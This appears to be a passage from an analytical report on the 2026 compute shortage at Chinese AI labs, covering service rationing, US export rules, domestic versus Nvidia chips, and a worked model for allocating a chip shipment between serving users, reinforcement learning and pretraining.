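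By April the shortage had reached customers. Caixin's *Computing Shortage Forces Chinese AI Firms to Ration Services* (2026) describes model developers and cloud providers throttling services, rationing access and raising prices. The details for each firm come from an AI-generated summary that Caixin published with the article, so they deserve a little less trust:

- Z.ai cut sales of its coding subscription in January to 20% of their earlier level, raised prices in February and March, and refunded subscribers on 13 April.
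- Alibaba Cloud stopped selling its basic coding package and often ran out of the premium one.
- DeepSeek had an outage of nearly twelve hours in late March.
- ByteDance switched off a phone feature of its Doubao assistant over the Spring Festival to save chips.
- Tencent Cloud and Baidu set periodic quotas for heavy users.

Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, blamed agents, which use tens or hundreds of times as many tokens per task. Alibaba's Qwen unit suspended non-essential operations over the same holiday to free chips, for model training according to one part of the summary. If that is right, Alibaba was protecting its training only weeks after Lin's speech, even though meeting demand already took up most of its chips.

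Moonshot is the clearest case of a lab that put serving first. On 19 July, soon after releasing Kimi K3, it stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because requests had nearly reached its cluster's capacity. It said it was putting all its compute into serving current subscribers, according to *WAIC观察｜模型越大算力越紧，国产AI集体死磕“利用率”* (吕, 2026), a report from the business news outlet Yicai. "All" is probably an exaggeration, but a company that turns away people who are ready to pay has a real shortage. Moonshot had also just finished training K3, so it could move chips to serving with less disruption to training than in the middle of a run.

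DeepSeek's shortage has lasted longer. It launched V4-Pro in April with limited throughput and said the price would fall significantly once Huawei's Ascend 950 supernodes, large groups of closely linked chips, shipped in volume in the second half of the year (ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek-V4* quotes the notice). DeepSeek cut the price in May, before those shipments, but raised it again in August. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 interprets the increase as a sign that DeepSeek still lacked high-end chips (*没有英伟达，大模型也能跑？*, 2026).

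In November DeepSeek limited its free users as well. They can now enter only about 40,000 characters at a time, can't continue a long conversation after seven idle days, and reach a cap after less than two hours of continuous use. 东方财富网's *调查｜国产算力 涉过那条河* (2026), an investigation by the newspaper *21st Century Business Herald*, reports these limits and counts at least eight outages since October. The outages are weak evidence of a compute shortage, because software faults also cause outages. The limits are better evidence, though DeepSeek loses hardly any revenue by imposing them, just usage data and goodwill. 财新网's *分析｜算力掣肘下 国产AI实验室如何保增长* (2026) dates the limits to 15 November, the day before the United States announced new restrictions on overseas data centres, so those restrictions probably didn't cause the limits.

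### Tencent's ranking of training and inference

Tencent has been more open about its choice than the other companies. On its 12 August earnings call, chief strategy officer James Mitchell said the first priority for capital spending was training larger and better Hunyuan models over the following months. Inference for Hunyuan and the other models behind WorkBuddy, Tencent's office agent, came second. *同比大增176%！腾讯二季度资本开支近528亿元加速AI算力布局* (黄, 2026) reports this ranking and quotes management describing WorkBuddy's growth as explosive. Tencent put training first even though it had plenty of demand to serve.

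On the same call, president Martin Lau said that Tencent could make a profit of more than 30% by selling compute it had ordered and prepaid a few months earlier. *二季度资本开支翻倍增长，马化腾称要构建“全新的腾讯”* (郑, 2026) reports that Tencent chose to use that compute for its own models and applications and rent out only what was left over.

Suppose an order cost 100 million yuan and would now sell for 130 million. Tencent should keep the chips only if it expects their best internal use to be worth more than 130 million. If it does keep them, the resale price is a minimum for the value that management puts on that use. A lab allocating its own chips should apply the same test and count renting out or reselling them as another use with a known price. However, Lau's figure covers only certain orders. He gave it while reassuring investors about a quarter in which capital spending had nearly tripled, and he presented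 renting out the chips as the fallback if Tencent's AI products disappointed.

By the next call, on 18 November, Tencent was shorter on training capacity but had more room for serving. Lau said that the new US rule would hurt training and that the next version of Hunyuan might take longer. *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026), a commentary on the call, reports Mitchell as saying that a surprisingly small number of domestic chips could now handle inference very effectively. Tencent had released a new Hunyuan version roughly every two months since April, so outsiders should be able to see any delay within the next few months.

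Tencent had also begun to sell more of its capacity. Its results announcement, 腾讯控股's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), attributes part of its cloud revenue growth to allocating more compute to GPU rental and selling model access. GPU rental revenue rose by more than 30% in one quarter.

A company that rents out chips has enough to serve its own users. The rentals also cast doubt on whether Tencent is short of training chips, because a company that badly needed them would keep any it could train on. One possible explanation is that the results cover July to September, before the US rule. Another is that the rented chips may be the wrong type for training, or in groups too small for a large run. Tencent hasn't published the types, so outsiders can't tell. 卫夕指北 suggests that investors wanted to see a return on the spending and that more efficient inference had left Tencent with spare capacity.

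Tencent's Hy4 Flash costs 95% less than Hy4, its main model, a saving large enough to matter when identifying a lab's binding constraint. Moving users to a smaller model can relieve a serving shortage within weeks, without any new chips, whereas nothing comparable shortens a pretraining run that has already started.

### The supply of chips in December 2026

On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule, effective 19 November, on data centres outside the United States that serve Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the terms in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it will provide Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". Data centres that already did so have until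 17 February 2027 to obtain one. Linked data centres count as a single site. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States.

A chip's total processing performance is its peak rate in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 has about 1,980 × 8 = 15,840 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s. That many chips would add usefully to a lab's serving capacity, since DeepSeek's whole service ran on about 1,800 chips with the same 8-bit peak in February 2025. But they would need about 320 days to repeat the 70-billion-parameter pretraining run from the earlier examples. Overseas capacity below the threshold is therefore usable for serving, experiments and generating rollouts, but hardly for pretraining a frontier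 model.

Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research estimates that Chinese firms get about 30% of their AI compute from data centres abroad (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*). According to the same article, the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, projected before the rule that Chinese firms' overseas capacity would grow from about 1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. If the rule holds, losing the 1.8 million they would have gained in 2027 would be a bigger loss for Chinese firms than losing the capacity they have now.

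Existing clusters are still running while their operators apply for licences, but expansion has already stopped. Kok and colleagues report that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries in South-east Asia and that bankers paused a $480 million loan for chips at a Malaysian site meant to serve ByteDance. An industry source in the *21st Century Business Herald* investigation describes a customer that cancelled plans for 100,000 chips overseas.

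Chips are also in short supply inside China, partly because of Beijing's decisions. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, although it holds some US export licences. The Chinese government has urged companies to buy domestic chips and has withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. The table compares these quantities by arithmetic performance.

| Source of chips | Number of chips | H100 equivalents | Position in early December 2026 |
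|---|---|---|---|
| Overseas data centres | not known | about 1,000,000 | Operators need US licences by 17 February |
| H200s awaiting entry from Hong Kong | 600,000 | 600,000 | No approval from Beijing |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR, planned 2026 output | 750,000 | about 370,000 | Long waits for the latest domestic chips |

The Huawei row uses the output plan in congressional testimony by Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, and counts each chip as about half an H100, as Epoch AI expects for the 950 series. By this measure, the H200s that Beijing is holding back would replace more than half of the overseas capacity, and they would suit pretraining better than the Huawei chips. If Beijing approved that one shipment, the chips would add the equivalent of more than a year and a half of Huawei's planned 950PR output.

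Domestic chip production can't grow quickly. Benjamin Ho, a Maybank strategist, told Kok and colleagues that SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer of advanced chips, is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. Chan names advanced manufacturing as the main near-term bottleneck, because US-led controls keep the best chipmaking equipment out of China. Chinese foundries still hope to raise advanced output fivefold within one to two years. Cambricon, a smaller chip designer, planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026.

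*国产大模型的黄仁勋变量* (李, 2026) reports that a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips, from the Blackwell generation, sold in China for more than 20 million yuan in November, five times its price in January. Buyers could not find a steady supply even at that price. Spread over four years of constant use, the purchase cost has risen from about $2 to about $10 per chip-hour, before electricity. This price shows that chips are scarce, but not which use is short of them. It does mean that every use must be more valuable to justify the chips, including chips that a lab bought cheaply, since the lab could sell them.

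Tencent and Alibaba have responded differently. Tencent accepts a later Hunyuan release and is withdrawing from some prepaid compute contracts. According to the *21st Century Business Herald*'s source, it will also cut some loss-making businesses to pay for chips next year. Lau expects the domestic supply chain to catch up, and the company's heavy spending will continue until 2028, according to 财新网's *腾讯投入AI拉低利润 算力投入持续至2028年* (2026). Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could scale back its long-term target for new data centres. He expects supply to be tightest over the next two years. Neither company has said it will serve fewer users.

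### Domestic chips for serving, Nvidia chips for training

Total compute can mislead because the chips aren't interchangeable. 李 interviewed four anonymous researchers, three at large technology firms and one at an independent lab. One of the three described running prefill on Nvidia chips and decode on domestic ones. Another runs checking tasks on H20s because those tasks would use only about 40% of a Blackwell chip.

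虎嗅网 gives figures for training. On post-training runs that update every weight of a trillion-parameter model, Huawei's Ascend 910C reaches 30% to 35% utilisation, compared with 40% to 50% for an H100. With a peak rate 0.76 times an H100's, the 910C does about

0.76 × 32.5 ÷ 45 = 0.55

times as much training work, or between 0.46 and 0.67 at the ends of the ranges. In memory bandwidth, which usually limits decode, it comes to 0.96 of an H100.

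Suppose a lab uses 4,000 H100s for decode and receives 4,000 910Cs. If it trains on the new chips, it gains the equivalent of 2,200 H100s for training. If it uses them for decode, they can replace about 3,800 H100s, which can then move to training. The second plan adds over 70% more training capacity than the first, and the lab doesn't have to rewrite its training software. The second plan stays ahead as long as the 910C uses its bandwidth at least 57% as efficiently as the H100.

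The exchange works only while the lab still has good training chips in its serving fleet. After that, the lab can use additional domestic chips only to serve more users or to train a model directly. The exchange also does little for a lab that serves on H20s, since each H20 it frees has only about 15% of an H100's arithmetic performance.

Sources disagree about how well domestic chips serve large models. Z.ai has an inference cluster of 100,000 domestic chips and serves all GLM-5.3-Flash traffic on domestic chips, according to 虎嗅网. Together with Mitchell's remark, this suggests that domestic chips are good enough. But a source in 东方财富网's article says that running Z.ai's GLM on domestic servers from before 2026, without supernodes, could cost twice as much per token as Z.ai charges. The same article describes a test at Tsinghua University that combined one company's newest domestic chips with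 foreign ones. The combination was nearly as efficient as an H200 but still not efficient enough for a commercial service. The accounts differ partly because they concern different models and chip generations. The newest systems seem to run small models well, but the case for serving the largest models on domestic chips is much weaker.

What labs have trained on mostly fits this division of work:

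- DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia chips, as ChinaTalk reports, after an attempt to move its training to Ascend that contributed to the delay. The *21st Century Business Herald*'s source is more specific, with rented H200s for training and Huawei chips mainly for inference.
- The researchers whom 李 interviewed still train mostly on Nvidia chips. One of them, at a large firm, said that as far as he knew his team did no post-training on domestic chips, but he thought a switch was only a matter of time.
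- Meituan is the main exception. It trained LongCat-2.0 on 50,000 domestic chips, having started with 1,000 and spent three years fixing problems with software, communication and stability.

Meituan's experience shows that a company can train a large model on domestic chips, but that learning to do so may take a long time. The researcher at the independent lab estimated three to six months just to adapt the software, which he said might be too long for a model company to wait. Later teams should find it easier, and competitors have already tried to hire Meituan's engineers.

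If labs train mostly on Nvidia chips and rent many of those abroad, losing the overseas clusters should hurt training first. The *21st Century Business Herald* reports that Chinese companies did most of their frontier pretraining overseas, on clusters of nearly 100,000 chips. A hypothetical lab with 100 equal chips might train on 30 overseas and 10 at home, and serve users with the other 60. Losing the overseas chips would cut its total compute by 30% but its training compute by 75%. To restore its training capacity, the lab would have to move half of its serving chips to training.

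Tencent's statements in November match this pattern, with training delayed and inference unaffected. But a lab can spread the shortage to inference. If its remaining chips can do both, it should move them from inference to training until one more chip would be equally valuable in either use. Outsiders might then see tighter usage limits and higher token prices a few months after the shortage first affected training. Domestic chips would reduce the effect on inference.

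RL requires both inference and training. A supplier of training data told 李 that a long agent task can take five to ten hours, and that when chips are scarce, labs generally only fine-tune on such tasks and skip RL. Domestic chips could in principle generate the rollouts, which take most of the chip time, while a small number of Nvidia chips update the model. Nothing in the interviews suggests that these labs do this yet. For a lab with a working domestic inference system, splitting the work this way may be the cheapest way to do more RL with the chips it can still buy.

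### Cloud companies and labs that rent

The next table gives a judgement for each company. It rests on the evidence above and on the details that follow it.

| Company | Main source of chips | Tighter limit at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Owned and rented | Training |
| ByteDance | Mostly rented | Probably training |
| Alibaba | Owned, with some rented | Unclear, but serving in January |
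| Z.ai | Its own domestic cluster for inference | Probably training |
| DeepSeek | Rented H200s and Huawei chips | Serving, with training close behind |
| Moonshot | Mostly rented | Serving in July, probably both now |
| MiniMax | Rented, now building its own | Unclear |

Ho expects Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba to do best in a competition for domestic capacity because they invested early in data centres and hardware. He considers Moonshot and MiniMax the most vulnerable, since they would have to rent from their rivals. An investor in 李's article expects the large companies to buy up every available chip in China once they can no longer rent abroad. Start-ups would then have to rent fewer chips or rent them for less time.

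The researchers' accounts support this distinction, although there are only four. Of the three researchers at large firms, one had more than a thousand chips at peak times but still wanted more for experiments. The other two said they had enough for now, although one, who had a few hundred chips for daily use, had noticed fewer Blackwell chips lately. The researcher at the independent lab sometimes spent half a day arguing for one or two servers. He thought his company could still train its next model by putting all its chips into one run, but it couldn't run a second attempt at the same time, so a failure would delay the whole programme. A lab in that position has a stronger reason than a large firm to use new chips for RL on an existing model, because RL can produce usable improvements at many points along the way.

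ByteDance is vulnerable despite its size. It has the largest AI budget of the Chinese firms, an estimated 450 billion yuan of capital spending this year, but rents 60% to 70% of its compute, according to experts in the *21st Century Business Herald* investigation. The paused Malaysian loan shows that at least some of that compute was to come from overseas. ByteDance has more alternatives for inference. *中美AI对弈之下的算力难题* (巨潮WAVE, 2026) mentions a plan to buy 50,000 chips from the Chinese designer Iluvatar for Doubao's inference.

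Start-ups also differ from one another. Z.ai had the harshest rationing of any lab in the spring, then moved much of its serving to domestic chips. In July it told investors it was confident it could do better than K3 with a model of the same size, but that a larger version would have to wait. Z.ai seems to have had a serving shortage that domestic chips partly relieved, leaving training as the next limit. MiniMax is trying the same approach but hasn't yet shown that its own domestic clusters can handle real traffic.

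DeepSeek is unusual because money isn't its main problem. It has raised more than 100 billion yuan and ordered 160,000 Huawei chips for a site in Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia. 虎嗅网 expects the site to open in 2027 or 2028. Until then, DeepSeek has to divide roughly the chips it has now between serving users and developing its next model. Its limits on free users suggest it has already begun to prioritize its paid service and research.

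### Shortages that more chips would not relieve

China uses less than 70% of its computing resources, and some new data centres use less than 30% of theirs, according to an industry estimate in the *21st Century Business Herald* investigation. Some local centres bought mostly mid-range and low-end chips that can't pretrain a large model or run agents with long contexts, and they lack engineers to tune the software. A lab that rents from these centres may get cheap capacity for small experiments but still face its main shortage.

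Training data may limit Chinese labs more than chips do. These labs have trained their models partly on the outputs of stronger American models, a practice called distillation. In October Anthropic said it had cut the amount of data unauthorised distillers obtained from Claude by about 90% to 99%. The data supplier in Li's article thinks such measures hurt Chinese models more than the chip shortage does. A supplier has an interest in saying so, but a researcher at a large firm made a similar complaint, estimating that a team may now need ten attempts to get the useful data it used to get in one.

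A lab that can't copy good answers has to pay experts for them or produce them with its own models. Experts are expensive and hard to organise. Producing and checking synthetic tasks takes chips, mostly for decode, so the data shortage will partly add to demand for inference. This makes it hard to tell whether a late model was held up by a shortage of chips or data, even when the lab blames chips, because the missing chips may be the ones that would have generated its training data.

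## Dividing a shipment: a worked allocation

A lab knows its own queue, training history and chip counts, so it can calculate what outsiders have to infer. A hypothetical lab has 20,000 H200s and receives 10,000 more. It uses 12,000 of its existing chips to serve users and 8,000 for research and development (R&D).

### The equal-spending rule

Epoch AI's rule for dividing compute between training and inference follows from a short minimisation. As before, β orders of magnitude more training compute replace α orders of magnitude of inference compute. If the lab now uses T for training and I for inference, it can get the same results at a total cost of

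C(t) = 10ᵝᵗT + 10⁻ᵅᵗI,

where t is how far it moves towards training. At t = 0 the slope of this cost is ln 10 × (βT − αI). If the slope is negative, more training would lower the total, and if it is positive, less training would. At the cheapest point the slope is zero:

βT = αI, so T ÷ (T + I) = α ÷ (α + β).

The cost curve bends upwards everywhere, so this point is a minimum. When α and β are equal, training and inference each get half.

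Epoch AI gives an example with α = 2 and β = 1, where ten times the training replaces a hundred times the inference. A lab that splits 300 units equally could get the same performance with about 283 by raising training from 150 to 189 and cutting inference from 150 to 95. A lab that starts with 200 on training and 100 on inference can't save anything by shifting the balance either way. The best split doesn't depend much on the exact exchange rate. One side should get more than ten times as much as the other only if α is more than ten times β or less than a tenth of it, and the evidence described earlier puts α at one to two times β.

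If α = β, the hypothetical lab should end up with 15,000 chips on each side, so 7,000 of the new chips would go to R&D and 3,000 to serving. If α = 2β, R&D would get all 10,000 new chips plus 2,000 of the older serving chips. Neither split depends on whether the lab has customers waiting.

If demand is fixed and every customer already gets an answer, 3,000 more serving chips can only make the answers longer. The rule shows how to produce a given result with the least compute, so it doesn't help the lab decide what to do with leftover chips. Demand can also exceed the lab's forecast. Suppose the lab used 100 units of compute for training and expected to use 100 for inference, but customers need 300. With α = β, the best plan would have been to use 173 for each. But the lab has already used the first 100 units, and training a new model from scratch would take another 173 to save 127 on inference.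 The lab should keep its current model, unless it can continue training that model for another 73 units.

A fixed stock of chips does not by itself change the best ratio of T to I. Combinations of T and I that give equal results have the same value of TᵅIᵝ, and the shares that maximize this value for a fixed total are the same as before. But a lab with a fixed stock has to take its training chips from this quarter's users, while a lab that can rent freely can train now and rent serving chips when users arrive. The formula also treats all chips as interchangeable, so it could assign training to chips that are only good at decode.

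The calculation assumes a fixed quality of results. When a rival releases something better, the most efficient way to produce the old quality may be worth nothing, and longer reasoning may not close the gap. DeepSeek's V4-Flash took about a quarter of V4-Pro's pretraining compute. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that V4-Flash got results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget, but stayed behind on knowledge and the hardest agent tasks. A lab that trails its rival in those areas has to use chips for training to catch up.

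### The assumptions

The chip's peak rate and rent come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM*. The serving rate comes from vLLM, an open-source inference software project, which reports 2,200 tokens a second per H200 on DeepSeek-style models, up from about 1,500 in earlier tests. A later vLLM blog post describes this as decode throughput, so the lab needs more chips for prefill. The rate is plausible for a working service, since the per-node figure in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* works out to 1,850 tokens a second for each of DeepSeek's H800s.

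| Assumption | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit rate | 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | Sourced: SemiAnalysis |
| Rent per chip-hour | $2 | Sourced: SemiAnalysis, $1.22 to $2.05 |
| Utilisation | 30% in pretraining, 10% in RL | Sourced: within the ranges of Denain and Wu |
| Model size | 37 billion active parameters | Sourced: DeepSeek-R1's size |
| Pretraining text | 33 trillion tokens | Sourced: V4-Pro's amount |
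| Decode output per chip | 2,200 tokens a second | Sourced: vLLM |
| Serving chips that do decode | 60% | Sourced: DeepSeek's 2025 service, rounded |
| Average load | 80% of peak | Sourced: DeepSeek's 2025 service, rounded |
| Average answer | 5,000 tokens, at a price of half a cent | Illustrative |
| Average user | 20 answers a day | Illustrative |
| Extra revenue from ten times as much pretraining, RL or reasoning | 30%, 20% and 20% | Illustrative |
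| Planning period | One year, with 90 days of training | Illustrative |
| Usable chips | All of them, at one site | Illustrative |

The revenue gains are the weakest assumption. Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts implies a ratio of 30:10:20. The table doubles the figure for RL because newer methods may have steeper slopes, and a later test undoes the doubling. The absolute sizes of all three gains are invented, and a lab would have to estimate them from its own releases.

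Pretraining the lab's model took 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (3.3 × 10¹³) = 7.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In 90 days, the 10,000 new chips could do any one of the following:

| Use | Amount | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.1 times the original run |
| RL | 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.6 billion rollouts of 10,000 tokens |
| Longer reasoning | 82 trillion tokens | answers 1.8 times as long for users of the existing 12,000 serving chips |
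| Serving | 82 trillion tokens | 9 million more users |

The number of rollouts is based on 8N FLOP per token for generation and one update. Shen and colleagues use 10N when a reference model also processes each rollout to keep the trained model from drifting too far. Using 10N would reduce the number of rollouts to 2.1 billion.

The 9 million users each ask a chatbot 20 questions a day. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the reported token use at Meta works out at about 1 million output tokens per employee per day. At that rate, the same chips would serve at most 900,000 people, and fewer if their prompts were long.

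### Three labs, one shipment

The plans can be compared by revenue. A serving chip with enough customers earns about $91 a day. A better model earns nothing extra during the 90 days of training, but it raises the revenue of the existing serving chips for the other 275 days. The new chips are available again after day 90 under every plan, so the comparison covers only their use in the first 90 days. Their rent would be the same for every use. The lab could also rent them out for $43 million.

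The three cases differ as follows:

- **The sold-out lab** turns away enough customers to fill all the new chips. Its RL so far took 10% as much compute as its pretraining.
- **The lab with spare capacity** has customers for only 9,000 of its 12,000 serving chips. Its RL so far took 1% as much compute as its pretraining.
- **The lab with a weak base model** pretrained on only 5 trillion tokens and has customers for 6,000 serving chips. Its RL took 10% as much compute as its pretraining, and ten times as much RL would raise its revenue by only 5%.

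The table shows what each lab gains if it puts the whole shipment to one use. The multiples compare RL, pretraining and answer length with what the lab had before.

| Use | Sold-out lab | Spare capacity | Weak base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | **$82 million** | $0 | $0 |
| RL | 11.5 times: $64 million | 106 times: **$91 million** | 70 times: $14 million |
| Pretraining | 2.8 times: $41 million | 3.1 times: $33 million | 20 times: **$59 million** |
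| Longer reasoning | 1.8 times: $5 million | 1.8 times: $4 million | 1.8 times: $3 million |

The pretraining figures account for the time needed to repeat the old RL programme on the new model. They are generous because they depend on the lab finding about 100 trillion tokens of good text and keeping the model at its present size.

**The sold-out lab.** Using all 10,000 chips for serving would gain $18 million more than using them all for RL. The RL gain is 21% of the $301 million that the existing serving chips earn in 275 days, based on log₁₀ 11.5 = 1.06 tenfold increases at 20% each. But the first chips in RL are worth far more than the last. The first 1,000 would gain $19 million in RL, compared with $8 million in serving. The best split is about 2,000 chips for RL and 8,000 for serving, which would gain $95 million. The equal-spending rule would put 7,000 in RL and 3,000 in serving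 and gain $80 million, less than serving alone.

**The lab with spare capacity.** RL is worth $58 million more than pretraining. A 106-fold increase in RL would probably hit a ceiling or a shortage of tasks, but RL would still be worth more than pretraining if it stopped improving the model after the first tenfold increase, which is worth $45 million. That first increase needs fewer than 900 of the chips for 90 days. If the lab can rent out chips at $2 an hour each, it should use 4,400 for RL and rent out 5,600, for a total of $100 million. Beyond about 4,400 chips, each additional chip would earn more in rent than it would add through RL.

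The lab should keep the lease short. Epoch AI estimates that token demand is growing roughly tenfold a year and inference capacity 3.4-fold. If this lab's demand grew tenfold a year, it would use up the lab's spare serving capacity in about 46 days.

For the lab with a weak base model, pretraining comes out $45 million ahead of RL. RL gains little because the model often fails on every rollout in a group, which leaves it nothing to learn from in that group.

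Pretraining first and then running RL earns even more. The lab can pretrain a new model on 33 trillion tokens, which takes all 10,000 chips 29 days, and spend the other 61 days on RL. The pretraining adds 25% to revenue. If each tenfold increase in RL still adds the usual 20% on the better base, RL adds another 33%. The total gain is $87 million, compared with $59 million from pretraining alone, and the lab needs only a third as much text as it would for pretraining alone.

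### Comparing the whole fleet

Suppose the sold-out lab announces that all 10,000 new chips will run inference. The new chips start serving users, but in the same week the lab moves 10,000 of its older inference chips to RL.

| Chips in use | Before | After, by the label | After, in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving | 12,000 | 22,000 | 12,000 |
| R&D | 8,000 | 8,000 | 18,000 |

The lab still turns away as many customers as before. The shipment has added RL capacity, so its value is $64 million instead of $82 million. The same confusion can arise in reverse, when a lab puts new chips in its training cluster and gives the old training chips to its serving team. In either case, the gain from a shipment is the value of the whole fleet after it arrives minus the fleet's value before.

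A correct count of chips can still be misleading, because the same chip can serve users by day and do research at night. DeepSeek AI Insights describes a DeepSeek system that works this way. At an average load of 80%, 10,000 new serving chips leave idle capacity equal to 2,000 chips working full time. If the sold-out lab puts the whole shipment into serving and uses the idle hours for RL, it gains up to $112 million, minus the value of the time lost in switching, compared with $95 million from a fixed split.

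The 12,000 older serving chips also have idle hours, equivalent to 2,400 chips running full time. If the lab hasn't been using those hours, it could gain about $33 million by using them for RL before the shipment arrives.

A fleet comparison should therefore count chip-hours by use, for old and new chips together, over at least a full week. Outsiders who can't get those figures can check whether usage limits and waiting times change after an "inference" shipment. If they don't, either demand grew as fast as capacity or the chips went elsewhere.

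### Which changes reverse the ranking

The table changes one assumption at a time and lists the two best uses of the whole shipment inside the lab, with their values in millions of dollars.

| Change | Sold-out lab | Spare capacity | Weak base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Serving 82, RL 64 | RL 91, pretraining 33 | Pretraining 59, RL 14 |
| RL slope halved | Serving 82, pretraining 41 | RL 46, pretraining 33 | Pretraining 59, RL 7 |
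| RL slope doubled | **RL 128**, serving 82 | RL 183, pretraining 33 | Pretraining 59, RL 28 |
| Answers of 15,000 tokens | Serving 27, RL 21 | RL 41, serving 27 | Pretraining 39, serving 16 |
| Planning period of six months | Serving 82, RL 21 | RL 30, pretraining 11 | Pretraining 19, RL 5 |
| Planning period of two years | **RL 149**, pretraining 96 | RL 213, pretraining 78 | Pretraining 138, RL 32 |
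| Half of the chips usable | **RL 48**, serving 41 | RL 78, pretraining 13 | Pretraining 45, RL 12 |

Only the sold-out lab's top-ranked use changes, because serving and RL start out close there. In the other two labs, the top use leads by a wide enough margin that a rough estimate would do.

**RL slope.** RL overtakes serving at the sold-out lab if each tenfold increase adds more than 26% to revenue. At the lab with spare capacity, the figure would have to fall from 20% to about 7% before pretraining won. A lab can measure the slope of its scores in trial runs, but the result depends on where on the curve it measures. Shen and colleagues differentiate the S-shaped curve described earlier and get

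slope = B × ln 10 × (R − R₀) ÷ (A − R₀) × (A − R).

In the earlier example, with a starting score of 20%, a ceiling of 65% and B = 1.7, the local slope is 7 points per tenfold increase in RL compute when the model scores 22%, 44 points at 42.5%, and 17 points at 60%. A short trial from an untrained starting point would therefore make RL look about a sixth as productive as it becomes at 42.5%.

**Chain length.** If answers run to 15,000 tokens and the price per answer stays the same, a fully used serving chip earns a third as much. Renting the chips out for $43 million is then worth more than any use in the table, at all three labs. The spare capacity also disappears, because serving the same customers takes 27,000 chips instead of 9,000. Long prompts can have an even larger effect. Epoch AI estimates that the same set of Blackwell chips can produce 20 billion output tokens a second with prompts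 of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million with prompts of 128,000.

RL can also make answers longer. If the sold-out lab's RL run raises revenue per answer by 21% but makes each answer 20% longer, the lab can give only five sixths as many answers, and the gain from RL falls from $64 million to about $3 million. The lab with spare capacity would lose nothing, because its idle chips can generate the extra tokens.

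RL becomes a better use of the chips than serving at the sold-out lab if the planning period is longer than about 15 months. If the period is six months, all three labs would do better to rent out the chips than to use them for any training.

The two-year figures assume that the improvement keeps its value, which is unlikely. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given capability falls 13-fold a year. If RL and reasoning are equally productive, 11.5 times as much RL improves the model as much as 11.5 times as much reasoning would, and falling prices would cancel that advantage in about 11 months. If the sold-out lab's 21% gain fades evenly over that time, RL is worth $40 million however long the planning period, and serving is again worth more.

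**Usable chips.** Losing half the chips halves the gain from serving but reduces the gain from RL by only a quarter, because RL has diminishing returns. At the sold-out lab, RL comes out ahead when fewer than about two thirds of the chips work. If fewer than 41% work, the lab's pretraining run would be no larger than the original and would gain nothing.

The loss can also affect only one use. If the 10,000 chips arrive at four sites far apart, all of them can serve users or generate rollouts, but only 2,500 can join a single pretraining run. The sold-out lab could then rule out pretraining immediately. The lab with a weak base model would still gain about $31 million from a pretraining run at one site, more than twice what it would gain from using all 10,000 chips for RL on the old model.

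The size of the queue needs the same scrutiny, because serving is worth more than RL at the sold-out lab only if the customers it turns away would fill at least 7,800 chips. If they would fill 5,000, serving is worth $41 million, which is less than RL.

### Common errors and their signs

A plan can overstate the H200's speed before any comparison begins. NVIDIA's specifications list 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, twice the rate assumed above, but that figure applies only to matrices in which half the numbers are zero, which ordinary training doesn't use.

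A measured serving rate can go out of date within weeks. In *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026) tracked V4-Pro on Nvidia's B200 chips. Better software alone raised output from about 300,000 to nearly 500,000 tokens a second per megawatt in six weeks. With the same improvement, the invented lab's 12,000 serving chips would do the work of 20,000, a gain of 8,000 chips, or four fifths of the shipment. H200s running an older model would probably gain less, but the lab should check how much software could add before it gives new chips to serving.

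| Error | Sign |
|---|---|
| Using a peak rate for sparse matrices | Measured utilisation is about half of what the plan assumed |
| Using an old serving rate | Output per chip keeps rising after software updates |
| Applying a decode rate to every serving chip | Output per chip across the fleet is far below the benchmark, and prompts wait for prefill |
| Counting chips delivered instead of chips working | The scheduler lists fewer chips than the invoice |
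| Comparing RL and pretraining in FLOP | RL's share of logged chip-hours is much larger than its share of the plan |
| Extending the RL curve as a straight line | The latest doubling of RL raised the score by less than the one before |
| Judging pretraining in small blocks | Pretraining gets no chips, however large the shipment |
| Going by the label on the new chips | The lab adds "inference" chips but gives no more answers a day |
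| Valuing a new serving chip at average revenue | Free use grows after an expansion and paid use doesn't |
| Ignoring the effect of RL on answer length | The same chips give fewer answers a day after a release |
| Counting an improvement for too long | Rivals offer the same quality for less before the planning period ends |
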